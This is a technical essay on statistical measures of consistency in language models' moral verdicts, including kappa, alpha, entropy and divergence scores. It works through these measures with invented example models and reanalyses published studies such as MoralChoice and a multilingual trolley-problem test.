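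The ordinal distance depends on how often the model gives each verdict, which makes it awkward for comparing models. If a model's totals were 80, 15 and 5, the distance from "wrong" to "partly wrong" would be 47.5², while the distance from "partly wrong" to "not wrong" would be only 10². Alpha can therefore weight the same disagreement differently for two models, even if both switch between those verdicts equally often. A researcher comparing models may prefer Krippendorff's interval distance, which assigns a fixed number to each verdict and squares the difference. In his example with missing values, alpha is 0.743 with no ordering, 0.815 with the ordinal distance and 0.849 with the interval distance, so a published alpha is hard to interpret without knowing the distance function.

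### The share of variance between dilemmas

With two verdicts and many repeats, kappa has a simple statistical meaning. Score "wrong" as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, and let $q_i$ be the probability that the model answers "wrong" on dilemma $i$. The average of the $q_i$ is the base rate $p$. Two repeats of dilemma $i$ disagree with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$, and two verdicts from the pool disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. The factors of two cancel:

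$$\kappa=1-\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)}{p(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the average variance of the verdicts within a dilemma. The denominator is the variance of all verdicts taken together, which is the sum of the variance within dilemmas and the variance between them:

$$p(1-p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i-p)^2$$

Substituting this into the formula for kappa leaves

$$\kappa=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i-p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

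So kappa is the share of the variance in verdicts that lies between dilemmas. Statisticians call this share an intraclass correlation.

Using the observed shares as the $q_i$ gives 0.64 for model A and 0.60 for model B, slightly more than their kappas. With only ten repeats, the shares differ between dilemmas partly by luck, and this inflates the variance between them. Fleiss' formula removes the inflation. If $R$ is the observed share of variance between dilemmas, then

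$$\kappa=1-\frac{n}{n-1}(1-R)$$

which gives 0.600 and 0.556 again.

A model can therefore have a high kappa only if it both repeats its verdicts and gives different verdicts on different dilemmas. If a researcher scored model A on only its first five dilemmas, where it answers "wrong" nine times out of ten, its pairwise flip rate would still be 0.200, but its kappa would be −0.11.

Whether this is desirable depends on the purpose. Krippendorff treats observers who cannot distinguish between units as having no reliability. That makes sense for diagnosis, because doctors who give every patient the same diagnosis agree perfectly, but their diagnoses are useless. But if every dilemma in a moral test describes an act of cruelty, a model that condemns almost all of them is consistent, and most people would think it right, even though its kappa may be close to zero.

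On the other hand, a model that gives the same verdict on a varied set of dilemmas may not be responding to their content, and a flip rate would not reveal this. Kappa could, but it combines two properties that a researcher might want to know separately. It also depends heavily on which dilemmas the researcher chose. A hospital's patients are a sample from a real population, so the variation between them is part of what the hospital has to deal with, but few sets of moral dilemmas are representative in this way.

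### One model in place of many raters

Human raters differ in how often they use each category, and statisticians disagree about how to treat this. Cohen's kappa, an older coefficient for two raters, calculates chance agreement from each rater's own base rates, whereas Fleiss' kappa pools them. As Gwet points out, Fleiss' kappa with two raters therefore reduces to Scott's pi, a coefficient from 1955, rather than to Cohen's kappa.

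Pooling is correct for repeats of an identical prompt. All the runs have the same underlying tendencies, so any difference between their base rates is due to chance.

Rewordings are more like human raters, because one wording can push the verdicts in one direction. Suppose a model answers "wrong" on two dilemmas out of ten under one wording, and on the same two and six more under another. The verdicts agree on four dilemmas. Under Cohen's kappa, which uses each wording's own base rate, expected agreement is only 0.32, so kappa is 0.12. Under Fleiss' kappa, which pools the verdicts into an even split, expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is −0.20. Fleiss' kappa is the better choice for a rewording test, because Cohen's kappa partly adjusts for the bias that the test is meant to detect.

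Agreement is also weaker evidence when it comes from a single model. If several people working separately put a case in the same category, that is some evidence that the category reflects the case and not one person's habits. Ten answers from one model share its training and its mistakes. A kappa of 1 would show that the model put each case in the same category every time, but not that another model or a person would agree with it.

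Repeats are easy to collect, but adding more does little to make up for a small number of dilemmas. The usual standard error for Fleiss' kappa hides this problem. It comes from a 1979 formula that assumes no agreement beyond chance, so it is suitable only for testing whether there is any. Gwet found that SPSS and other statistics packages were using it to report precision. In his simulation, nominal 95% confidence intervals based on this formula contained the true kappa only 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for intervals based on his own formula.

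For model B, the 1979 formula gives a standard error of 0.047 and Gwet's gives 0.181. A's kappa and B's differ by 0.044, so ten dilemmas are far too few to establish that A is the more consistent model. The bootstrap also estimates uncertainty, by recalculating the coefficient on many random resamples of the data. The software described in *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) does this for alpha. The bootstrap should resample dilemmas, since repeats of the same dilemma are not independent evidence about how the model would behave on new ones.

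### Verbal scales

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, most commonly using a scale from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* lists the labels as "fair" for values from 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that.

These words say nothing about what a kappa means for someone using the model. For one simple case the translation is easy. If two verdicts are equally common overall and every dilemma splits in the same proportion, the following rates hold for many repeats:

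| Kappa | Pairwise flip rate | Answers that differ from the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 5% |

A model with "substantial" agreement may thus contradict its usual verdict about once in nine answers. This might be acceptable in a survey of model opinions but unacceptable in a tool that screens medical cases. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text hosted by the University of York, similarly says that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment is used.

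The labels also depend on how many verdicts a test allows. A model that gives its favoured verdict 85% of the time, with the rest spread evenly, has a kappa of about 0.49 ("moderate") when there are two equally common verdicts and 0.66 ("substantial") when there are five.

Many researchers also treat 0.8 as the threshold for reliable data. The number comes from a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 book on content analysis that correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when the reliability of the coding was below 0.8. The remark was about how coding errors weaken later statistical analysis in one field, so it may be relevant to a researcher who uses a model to label thousands of texts. There is no obvious reason to use the same threshold to decide whether a model's moral verdicts are consistent enough.

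### A trolley test with five paraphrases

*Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of applying Fleiss' kappa to moral verdicts. Its dilemmas describe a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which must hit one of two people or groups, such as a boy or an elderly man. Most of the study compares models' choices with those of people around the world, but one experiment tests whether the models' choices stay the same when the prompts are reworded.

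For that experiment, GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of the opening sentence. The researchers tested two models that Meta released in 2024, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, in 14 languages, including English, Chinese, Khmer and Yoruba. They set the temperature to zero, so the differences should come almost entirely from the wording. The paraphrases are mild, although one puts the two groups "at risk", whereas in the original the car is about to kill one group.

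| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| At least four of five paraphrases agree | 75.9% |
| Average agreement between two paraphrases | 81% |
| Average Fleiss' kappa between two paraphrases | 0.56 |

The kappa of 0.56 is an average over pairs of paraphrases. Jin and colleagues say the larger model was more consistent, but they don't report separate kappas for the two models or for the 14 languages. They describe the outputs as relatively consistent and cite Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.56 is "moderate".

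The 75.9% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that chose at random between two options would score 37.5%: at least four of five coin tosses match in 12 of the 32 possible outcomes. The observed result is about 61% of the way from 37.5% to 100%. Jin and colleagues add that consistency is higher if only three of the five paraphrases need to agree, but when there are only two options, at least three of the five answers always agree.

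If every sample had five usable answers and the 81% is an average over all pairs, the 81% and the 75.9% together imply that about 65% of samples were unanimous, 11% split 4 to 1 and 24% split 3 to 2. Most of the inconsistency would then come from the 3-to-2 samples, where the models were almost evenly divided, as with model B, and less from occasional stray answers.

If the two choices had been equally common, 81% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.62, which counts as "substantial". The lower kappa of 0.56 suggests that one choice made up about 68% of the answers. The models' overall preference for that choice was therefore enough to move the result out of the "substantial" category.

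In a separate test, Jin and colleagues swapped the order of the two groups. Llama 3 8B kept its choice 94.1% of the time and Llama 3 70B 95.8%. These raw percentages are much higher than the 81% for paraphrases. This suggests that rewording the introduction changed more choices than reversing the options did, though the two tests may not have covered the same mix of languages.

### Three runs of the same judge

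Krippendorff's alpha appears more often in research on models that grade other models' output. Haldar and Hockenmaier (*Rating Roulette*, 2025) used it to measure what they call self-reliability, a judge model's agreement with itself over several runs with the same prompt and settings. Their tasks are not moral, but the table of verdicts has the same form as in a test of moral consistency. They ran each of three open-weight models three times at a temperature of 0.6.

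On MT-Bench, the judge compares two chatbots' conversations with a user and picks the better one or declares a tie. On SummaC, it labels a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source article.

| Judge | Alpha on MT-Bench | Alpha on SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.265 | 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.507 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.563 | 0.788 |

None of the six values reaches 0.8, and Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that the judges are extremely volatile on MT-Bench. Even the best judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases. This implies a pairwise flip rate between 26% and 39%, depending on how many of the remaining cases received three different verdicts. A judge that picked at random from three equally likely verdicts would give the same verdict in all three runs on 11% of cases.

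The two columns are not strictly comparable. Haldar and Hockenmaier used the ordinal distance for MT-Bench, ranking a tie between the two possible winners, and counted all disagreements equally for SummaC. The ordinal distance changes both the observed and the expected disagreement, so it can raise or lower alpha. Haldar and Hockenmaier write that it often lowers alpha because it increases the observed disagreement, but it raised alpha in Krippendorff's example. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from the choice of distance.

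They also tried up to ten runs and found no significant effect on self-reliability. This is expected of a measure based on pairs of runs, although the 61.3% would probably have fallen with more runs.

Human judges agreed with one another on MT-Bench with an alpha of 0.478, lower than the self-reliability of two of the three models. That doesn't make the models better judges, because the human score compares different people, who may have different standards, while each model's score compares its own repeated judgments. It would be fairer to compare the models with how often one person repeats the same judgment, but Haldar and Hockenmaier had no data on that.

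Switching off random sampling would make each judge's verdicts identical from run to run and give an alpha of 1, but it did not improve accuracy on SummaC. Qwen3-32B scored 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% on an average single run with sampling, and 80.6% by majority vote over three runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier call the drop without sampling a loss of performance, but for all three judges it was no larger than the standard deviation between single runs.

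## Entropy over answer distributions

Shannon entropy measures how spread out the verdicts on a dilemma are. It is zero when all repeats agree and highest when every verdict is equally common. Like a flip rate, it uses only the rows of the verdict table and ignores base rates. Entropy gives a single stray answer more weight than most flip rates do. It also suits rewording tests, because the entropy of the pooled answers splits exactly into variation within each wording and differences between wordings.

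### The entropy of one dilemma

A verdict that makes up a share $p$ of the answers carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, so a rare verdict carries more than a common one. Entropy is the average over all the answers to a dilemma:

$$H_i=-\sum_j \frac{n_{ij}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{ij}}{n}$$

A verdict that never occurs adds nothing to the entropy. When ten answers split 9 to 1, the common verdict carries 0.152 bits and the rare one carries 3.322 bits, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

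| Split of ten answers | 10–0 | 9–1 | 8–2 | 7–3 | 6–4 | 5–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in bits | 0 | 0.469 | 0.722 | 0.881 | 0.971 | 1 |

With ten answers split between two verdicts, the first dissenting answer raises entropy to almost half of its one-bit maximum, the second adds 0.253 bits, and the fifth adds only 0.029. One dissenting answer in nine gives 0.50 bits, and Moore and colleagues use this example to argue that entropy falls too slowly as answers converge.

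Averaged over the ten dilemmas, entropy is 0.469 for model A, 0.400 for B and 0.235 for C. C is again the most consistent, but B is now more consistent than A, although A has the lower pairwise flip rate. An even split adds as much entropy as 2.1 stray answers on separate dilemmas, so B's four even splits add less than A's ten stray answers. B's splits add more to the pairwise flip rate, where each one is equivalent to 2.8 stray answers.

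The extra weight entropy gives to a first dissenting answer may help a researcher looking for rare failures, because a single contradiction is informative when a model almost never contradicts itself. But a dissenting answer can also come from a misread question or a parsing error, and entropy gives those extra weight too.

### Estimates from few repeats

The formula uses the observed shares in place of the model's true probabilities. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate, and on average it is too low. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three sampled answers will all match 73% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Otherwise they will split 2 to 1, giving an estimate of 0.918 bits. The average estimate is therefore about 0.25 bits, while the true entropy is about 0.47 bits.

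| Repeats | True split 99/1 | True split 90/10 | True split 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.248 | 0.689 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.316 | 0.832 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.385 | 0.923 |
| 30 | 0.060 | 0.444 | 0.976 |
| True entropy | 0.081 | 0.469 | 1.000 |

When consistency is measured by entropy, the same model looks less consistent the more often a researcher runs it. The pairwise flip rate doesn't have this bias, so it is easier to compare across studies with different numbers of repeats.

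If all $K$ verdicts are possible and $n$ is fairly large, the shortfall is roughly

$$\frac{K-1}{2n}\ \text{nats}$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat equals 1.443 bits. With ten repeats, the shortfall is 0.05 nats (0.072 bits) for two verdicts and 0.29 bits for five. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back. For a 90/10 split and ten repeats, it raises the average estimate from 0.385 to 0.457 bits, close to the true value of 0.469.

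$K$ is hard to choose. A model may have no real chance of answering "not wrong" to a question about murder, so the estimate of zero is already right and the correction would make it wrong. Analysts often count only the verdicts that appear in the row, but this leaves every unanimous row uncorrected, including those that are unanimous by chance. Counting this way raises A's entropy to 0.541, B's to 0.429 and C's to 0.271. The order stays the same, but the gap between A and B widens from 0.069 to 0.112.

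### Token probabilities or sampled answers

A researcher can avoid the sampling bias by reading the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). If the prompt asks for "A" or "B" and nothing else, the researcher can compute the entropy from the probabilities of those two tokens after a single query. Moore and colleagues did this for their multiple-choice questions.

The method has two main limitations. First, many companies do not release these probabilities. When Scherrer and colleagues ran their survey in 2023, neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 provided them. Second, a model can express the same choice in many ways. Scherrer and colleagues define the probability of an action as the total probability of all token sequences that express a preference for it, but there are far too many sequences to add up. They therefore sampled answers, matched each one to an action, and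 estimated each action's probability from its share of the answers.

The probability of the first token can also be misleading. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others, which found that it does not match the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. The problem is probably worse for models that reason at length before answering. Their reasoning has usually determined the final "A" or "B" before they write it, so the probability of that token reflects one line of reasoning, not how often the model would choose A across many runs. Repeated sampling is safer for these models, despite its bias.

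### Entropy within and between wordings

Suppose a researcher gives a model the same dilemma in several wordings, and let $p_z$ be the distribution of the model's verdicts under wording $z$. The entropy of $p_z$ measures the model's uncertainty under that wording. Scherrer and colleagues call it *action entropy*, because the verdicts in their study are choices between two actions. They call its average over the wordings question-form-specific entropy (QF-E).

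Averaging the answer distributions across wordings, with equal weight, gives $\bar p$. Its entropy, $H(\bar p)$, is the *marginal action entropy*, which measures how uncertain the answer is when the wording is chosen at random.

A third quantity measures how far the wordings differ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\bar p$ to $p_z$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_z\,\|\,\bar p)=\sum_a p_z(a)\log_2\frac{p_z(a)}{\bar p(a)}$$

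The Kullback–Leibler divergence of one wording's answer distribution from the mean distribution across all wordings is zero if the two distributions are the same. Its average over the wordings is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Scherrer and colleagues define *question-form consistency* (QF-C) as one minus that average.

The three quantities fit together. Splitting the logarithm in the divergence into $\log_2 p_z(a)-\log_2\bar p(a)$ and averaging over wordings, the first part becomes minus the average entropy within a wording and the second becomes the entropy of the pool. With $m$ wordings,

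$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_z H(p_z)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_z \mathrm{KL}(p_z\,\|\,\bar p)$$

Marginal entropy is thus QF-E plus one minus QF-C. The following invented models each face one dilemma in six wordings:

| Share of "wrong" under the six wordings | Marginal entropy | Within wordings (QF-E) | Between wordings | QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% under all six | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100% under three, 0% under three | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
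| 90% under three, 10% under three | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 100% under five, 0% under one | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 90% under all six | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first three models have the same marginal entropy, but the first is undecided and the second is certain every time. A model that always picks whichever option comes first would produce the second pattern.

### The MoralChoice survey

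Scherrer and colleagues applied these measures in 2023 to 28 models from seven companies, ranging from a Google model with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. Their survey, MoralChoice, has two sets of scenarios:

- **687 unambiguous scenarios** offer one clearly better action, such as slowing down for a pedestrian or driving into them. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, and three human annotators voted on whether each choice was clear.
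- **680 ambiguous scenarios** offer two actions that both seem bad, such as helping a terminally ill mother to die or refusing her request. The researchers wrote 100 by hand, and an older OpenAI model generated more from those examples.

The six question forms came from three templates. One asked the model to answer A or B, another asked it to repeat word for word the action it preferred, and the third asked it to answer yes or no when asked if it preferred the first action to the second. The researchers sampled answers at temperature 1, taking five per form for each unambiguous scenario and ten per form for each ambiguous one.

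In the unambiguous scenarios, six of the smallest models were much less certain than the rest, for two reasons that marginal entropy alone would not have distinguished. Three OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001) were certain within each form but changed their choice between forms. One Google model and two from the BigScience project were consistent across forms but uncertain within them.

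Scherrer and colleagues found that both the order of the actions and the choice of template changed the OpenAI models' answers. They suggest that these models had seen fewer yes-or-no comparisons during training than questions in the other two formats. This is a hypothesis, since they had no access to the training data.

Seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude v1.3 and Google's PaLM 2, had clearer preferences than the rest in the ambiguous scenarios, with an average marginal entropy of 0.7 bits. Scherrer and colleagues interpret this as a split of about 80 to 20. A single scenario with an entropy of 0.7 bits does have roughly that split, but an average of 0.7 could also come from even splits on 70% of scenarios and no variation on the rest.

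Across the survey, most models were certain within each form, but only some of these were consistent between forms. A model's consistency between forms changed little between unambiguous and ambiguous scenarios. This suggests that sensitivity to wording depended largely on the model, while uncertainty depended more on the difficulty of the question.

However, the thresholds for "certain" (QF-E below 0.7) and "consistent" (QF-C above 0.6) are loose. Suppose a model chose one action 82% of the time under three forms and 18% of the time under the other three, on every scenario. Its QF-E and QF-C would both be 0.68, so it would count as certain and consistent even though its pooled answers split evenly.

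Small samples also bias the two components in opposite directions. Entropy within a form is estimated from only five or ten answers and comes out too low. The marginal entropy is estimated from the pool of 30 or 60 answers and is nearly unbiased, so the difference between the two, which measures inconsistency, comes out too high. A model that tossed a fair coin under every form would have a true inconsistency of zero, but its measured value would average about 0.14 with five answers per form and 0.06 with ten. This bias alone isn't enough to cross the 0.4 threshold, but it could push a borderline model over. Using fewer samples for the unambiguous scenarios also made models look slightly more certain there.

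Invalid answers could instead raise QF-E. When a model gave no valid answer under a question form, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a 50/50 split, which has the maximum entropy. Most models rarely gave invalid answers in the unambiguous scenarios, but the smallest models gave them more often, so part of their apparent uncertainty may have been failure to follow the format.

Low entropy also does not indicate which action a model prefers. In some unambiguous scenarios, at least seven models chose the worse action with a probability of 75% or more. These scenarios often involved actions in games, such as faking a foul in basketball or taking a shortcut in a marathon.

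### Measuring distance instead of counting top answers

Moore and colleagues decided against using entropy in their 2024 study of value-laden questions. The version they considered takes the model's most likely answer to each paraphrase of a question and calculates the entropy of those answers. They object that this discards the model's confidence in each answer.

Suppose a model assigns "yes" a probability of 51% under one paraphrase and 49% under another. Its top answers are "yes" and "no", and the entropy of that list is 1 bit, the maximum. A model that moves from 99% to 1% gets the same score. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two answer distributions distinguishes the models, at 0.0003 bits for the first and 0.92 bits for the second.

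They also objected that entropy falls slowly when only one answer in nine disagrees. Switching to the divergence used by Scherrer and colleagues would not solve this, because if a model is certain under every paraphrase, the entropy within each paraphrase is zero and the divergence equals the entropy of the top answers. Moore and colleagues instead measured distance from a *centroid*, the distribution with the smallest average divergence from all the others. With eight identical answers and one opposite answer, the centroid lies almost exactly on the majority, so the eight add very little to the score.

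They use an unusual scale, with reported upper limits of about 0.46 for two options and 0.56 for three. These limits match the square root of the divergence in nats. If they use that square root, one opposite answer in nine scores about 27% of the maximum, compared with 50% for entropy. But a square root enlarges small differences and makes their scores hard to compare with those of Scherrer and colleagues.

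Moore and colleagues found large models relatively consistent, but much more so on some topics than others. Across related questions, Llama 3 70B had an inconsistency score of about 0.4 on euthanasia, near the maximum of 0.46, and about zero on women's rights. Its average over American topics was 0.19, compared with 0.12 for the version without fine-tuning and 0.29 for 84 human participants.

The comparison with humans probably makes the models look more consistent relative to people than they are. The researchers had token probabilities for the models but only a single answer from each person to each question. A model that gives "yes" a 60% probability on one question and "no" a 60% probability on the next gets a low inconsistency score, because the two distributions are close. A person who is just as torn must pick an answer each time, and if the two answers differ, they count as complete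 opposites. Sampling one answer per question from the models would have made the comparison fairer.

### Sensitivity paired with consistency

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, kept entropy but paired it with a distance that answers a different question. Their *sensitivity* is the entropy of a model's predictions over rewordings of the prompt, divided by its maximum for the number of options. Their *consistency* compares two different items that have the same correct label. If $p$ and $q$ are the pooled distributions of predictions for the two items, then

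$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p(c)-q(c)|$$

The subtracted term is the total variation distance. With two options, this is the difference in either option's share, so distributions of 90/10 and 80/20 are 0.10 apart. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.014 bits, which can't be read directly as a difference in shares.

The two scores can combine in any way. A model that always predicts the same class has zero sensitivity and perfect consistency, while one that guesses at random has maximum sensitivity and nearly perfect consistency, because its predictions are equally scattered on every item. High consistency in this sense therefore doesn't imply reliable answers. It also differs from question-form consistency, which compares answers to different wordings of one dilemma.

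Errica and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on five text-classification tasks, none of them about morality. They used 30 rewordings of each prompt and a temperature of zero. They found a correlation of −0.03 between sensitivity and consistency after excluding results with a sensitivity below 0.05.

Entropy for individual items also helped the researchers find an omission in a prompt. On a task that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the ten items with the highest sensitivity for Llama 3 all asked for a date. The prompt did not specify that dates belonged to the class "Number". After the researchers added a sentence explaining this, correct predictions on those ten items rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. High entropy on a group of moral dilemmas might similarly result from an unclear definition of a verdict rather than from moral uncertainty.

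Sensitivity is easy to apply to moral questions because it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Consistency is harder to apply because a researcher would have to group dilemmas that deserve the same verdict, and which ones do is often what people dispute.

### Marginal entropy in a debate experiment

Researchers still use these measures on newer models. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models debating contested questions argued better for positions they already favoured. To identify those positions, they first asked each model 300 questions several times, 200 of them from MoralChoice.

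The paper reports marginal action entropy for four models, based on six answers per question from each. Answers fall into three categories (the two positions and a refusal to take either), so the maximum entropy is about 1.10 nats.

| Model | Mean entropy (nats) | Highest entropy on one question (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0106 | 0.637 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0119 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0124 | 0.451 |
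| o3 | 0.0207 | 1.011 |

All four means are close to zero, and Carro and colleagues conclude that the models are generally consistent under repeated sampling. They call their measure marginal action entropy, but they calculated it from repeats of an identical prompt. It is therefore action entropy rather than the marginal action entropy of Scherrer and colleagues, and it leaves out any effect of wording.

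They tested the wording separately by paraphrasing each question, and discarded the 155 of 300 questions on which at least one of the four models changed its position. The models must therefore have changed position on at least 13% of the questions on average. Together with the entropies, this suggests that the models are nearly certain under each wording but give different answers under different wordings, as Scherrer and colleagues found for several older models.

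The published entropies also seem to cover only the 145 questions that passed this filter. With six answers, a 5 to 1 split has an entropy of 0.451 nats, the smallest value above zero. This is also GPT-4o's highest value, so every question on which its answers varied must have split 5 to 1. Four such questions out of 145 give the published mean of 0.0124, but no whole number of them out of 300 would. Because the 145 questions were already selected for stability, the entropies would probably have been higher on the full set.

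In the same reconstruction, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each gave mixed answers on three questions, GPT-4o on four and o3 on five. Carro and colleagues describe Claude and Gemini as the most self-consistent, but a difference of one question in 145 is too small to support a ranking.

Even the ranking of Gemini and GPT-4o depends on the measure. GPT-4o gave mixed answers to four questions, each split 5 to 1, while Gemini gave mixed answers to three, one split 5 to 1 and two split 4 to 2. Gemini has the lower entropy, but GPT-4o has the lower pairwise flip rate (0.92% against 0.97%) and fewer minority answers (four against five).

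## What skewed base rates do to each score

Model C has the lowest pairwise flip rate of the three invented models (0.100) but also the lowest kappa (−0.05), because 95 of its 100 verdicts are "not wrong". Since 1990, statisticians have argued about whether a low kappa in such cases is a defect of the coefficient or a correct result.

### Model C's kappa

C's observed agreement is one minus its flip rate, or 0.900. Two verdicts drawn from its pool agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so

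$$\kappa=\frac{0.900-0.905}{1-0.905}=-0.05$$

Kappa's denominator is only 0.095, so small changes in agreement change kappa a lot. C's five "wrong" verdicts fall on five different dilemmas. If all five had fallen on the same dilemma, its flip rate would be 0.056 and its kappa 0.42. When base rates are this skewed, kappa depends almost entirely on how the few rare verdicts are spread across dilemmas.

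C's flip rate is also less impressive than it looks. A "wrong" verdict adds most to the flip rate when it is the only one in its row, so C's rate of 0.100 is the highest that five "wrong" verdicts could produce in this table. C's entropy (0.235 bits), majority-deviation rate (5%) and non-unanimity rate (50%) are also the highest possible with five such verdicts. Given how rarely C answers "wrong", it was as inconsistent as it could be about when to do so.

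Skewed base rates put a general limit on these scores. If the base rates are $p$ and $1-p$ and there are many repeats, the pairwise flip rate cannot exceed $2p(1-p)$, and the average entropy cannot exceed the entropy of the pool. For an even split the limits are 0.5 and 1 bit. For a 95/5 split they are 0.095 and 0.286 bits. (With ten repeats the first limit is slightly higher, at 0.106.)

In the extreme case, a model answers "not wrong" to everything. Its flip rates and entropy are zero, which indicates perfect consistency. Its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero, and alpha is undefined for the same reason. If the model instead answers "wrong" once in a hundred answers, kappa is −0.01.

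### The two paradoxes

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in a 1990 paper, *High agreement but low kappa*. Shankar and Bangdiwala summarize that paper's two paradoxes in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014). The first is that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category is much more common than the other, as with model C.

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own base rates. Two raters who favour the same category can therefore get a lower kappa than two who favour opposite ones, even if both pairs agree equally often. For example, suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas "permissible" or "impermissible" once under each of two wordings, and the verdicts match on 60. If it answers "permissible" 60 times under the first wording and 70 times under the second, kappa is 0.13. If it answers "permissible" 60 times under the first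 and 30 times under the second, kappa is 0.26.

- If it answers "wrong" 70 times under both wordings, chance agreement is 0.58 and Cohen's kappa is 0.05.
- If it answers "wrong" 70 times under one wording and 30 times under the other, chance agreement is 0.42 and Cohen's kappa is 0.31.

The second model gets the higher score even though different wordings push its verdicts in different directions. Fleiss' kappa, which pools the verdicts, is 0.05 for the first model and 0.20 for the second. The first paradox explains the remaining difference, since the second model's pooled verdicts are evenly split. For repeats of an identical prompt, only the first paradox matters much.

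### Other corrections for chance

Several alternatives keep kappa's general formula but calculate chance agreement differently. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient ignores the base rates and assumes that a model answering by chance would choose each of the $k$ verdicts equally often:

$$BP=\frac{\bar P-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

For C this is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.80. Xie points out in *Agree or Disagree?* that Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published the same formula in 1954, and that at least five later proposals, including Brennan and Prediger's from 1981, are equivalent to it.

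Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1. He assumed that raters guess on only some of the cases, so chance agreement should never be very high. AC1 defines it as

$$P_e^{AC1}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

With two verdicts, AC1's chance-agreement term is largest (0.5) when the verdicts are equally common and falls towards zero as one becomes dominant. For C it is 0.095, so AC1 is (0.900 − 0.095)/0.905 = 0.89.

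The three coefficients are easy to compare when there are two verdicts. Let $d$ be the difference between the two base rates, and let $S=2\bar P-1$. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{S-d^2}{1-d^2}\qquad BP=S\qquad AC1=\frac{S+d^2}{1+d^2}$$

For a given level of agreement, skew lowers kappa, leaves Brennan–Prediger unchanged and raises AC1. If 90% of pairs agree, the values are as follows:

| Base rates | Kappa | Brennan–Prediger | AC1 |
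|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70/30 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 80/20 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 90/10 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 95/5 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested a different solution in a companion paper, which was to report agreement separately for each category. For repeated verdicts, agreement on verdict $j$ is the chance that a second repeat gives $j$ when the first one did:

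$$A_j=\frac{\sum_i n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{\sum_i n_{ij}(n-1)}$$

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.05 |
| Brennan–Prediger | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "wrong" | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Agreement on "not wrong" | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

When C answers "not wrong", another repeat of that dilemma gives the same verdict 94.7% of the time. When it answers "wrong", no other repeat of that dilemma gives the same verdict. These two figures also explain its kappa. C answers "not wrong" 95.0% of the time overall, so one "not wrong" verdict on a dilemma doesn't make another more likely.

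### The dispute over low values

Gwet regards a low kappa in such cases as a flaw. In his later paper on Fleiss' kappa, he writes that the coefficient can be "unduly low" when raters agree almost perfectly.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, agree with Gwet and recommend AC1 in every case. In their example, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials as randomizing either individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84.2% of the trials, but kappa was only 0.042. AC1 was 0.881, which they consider more plausible.

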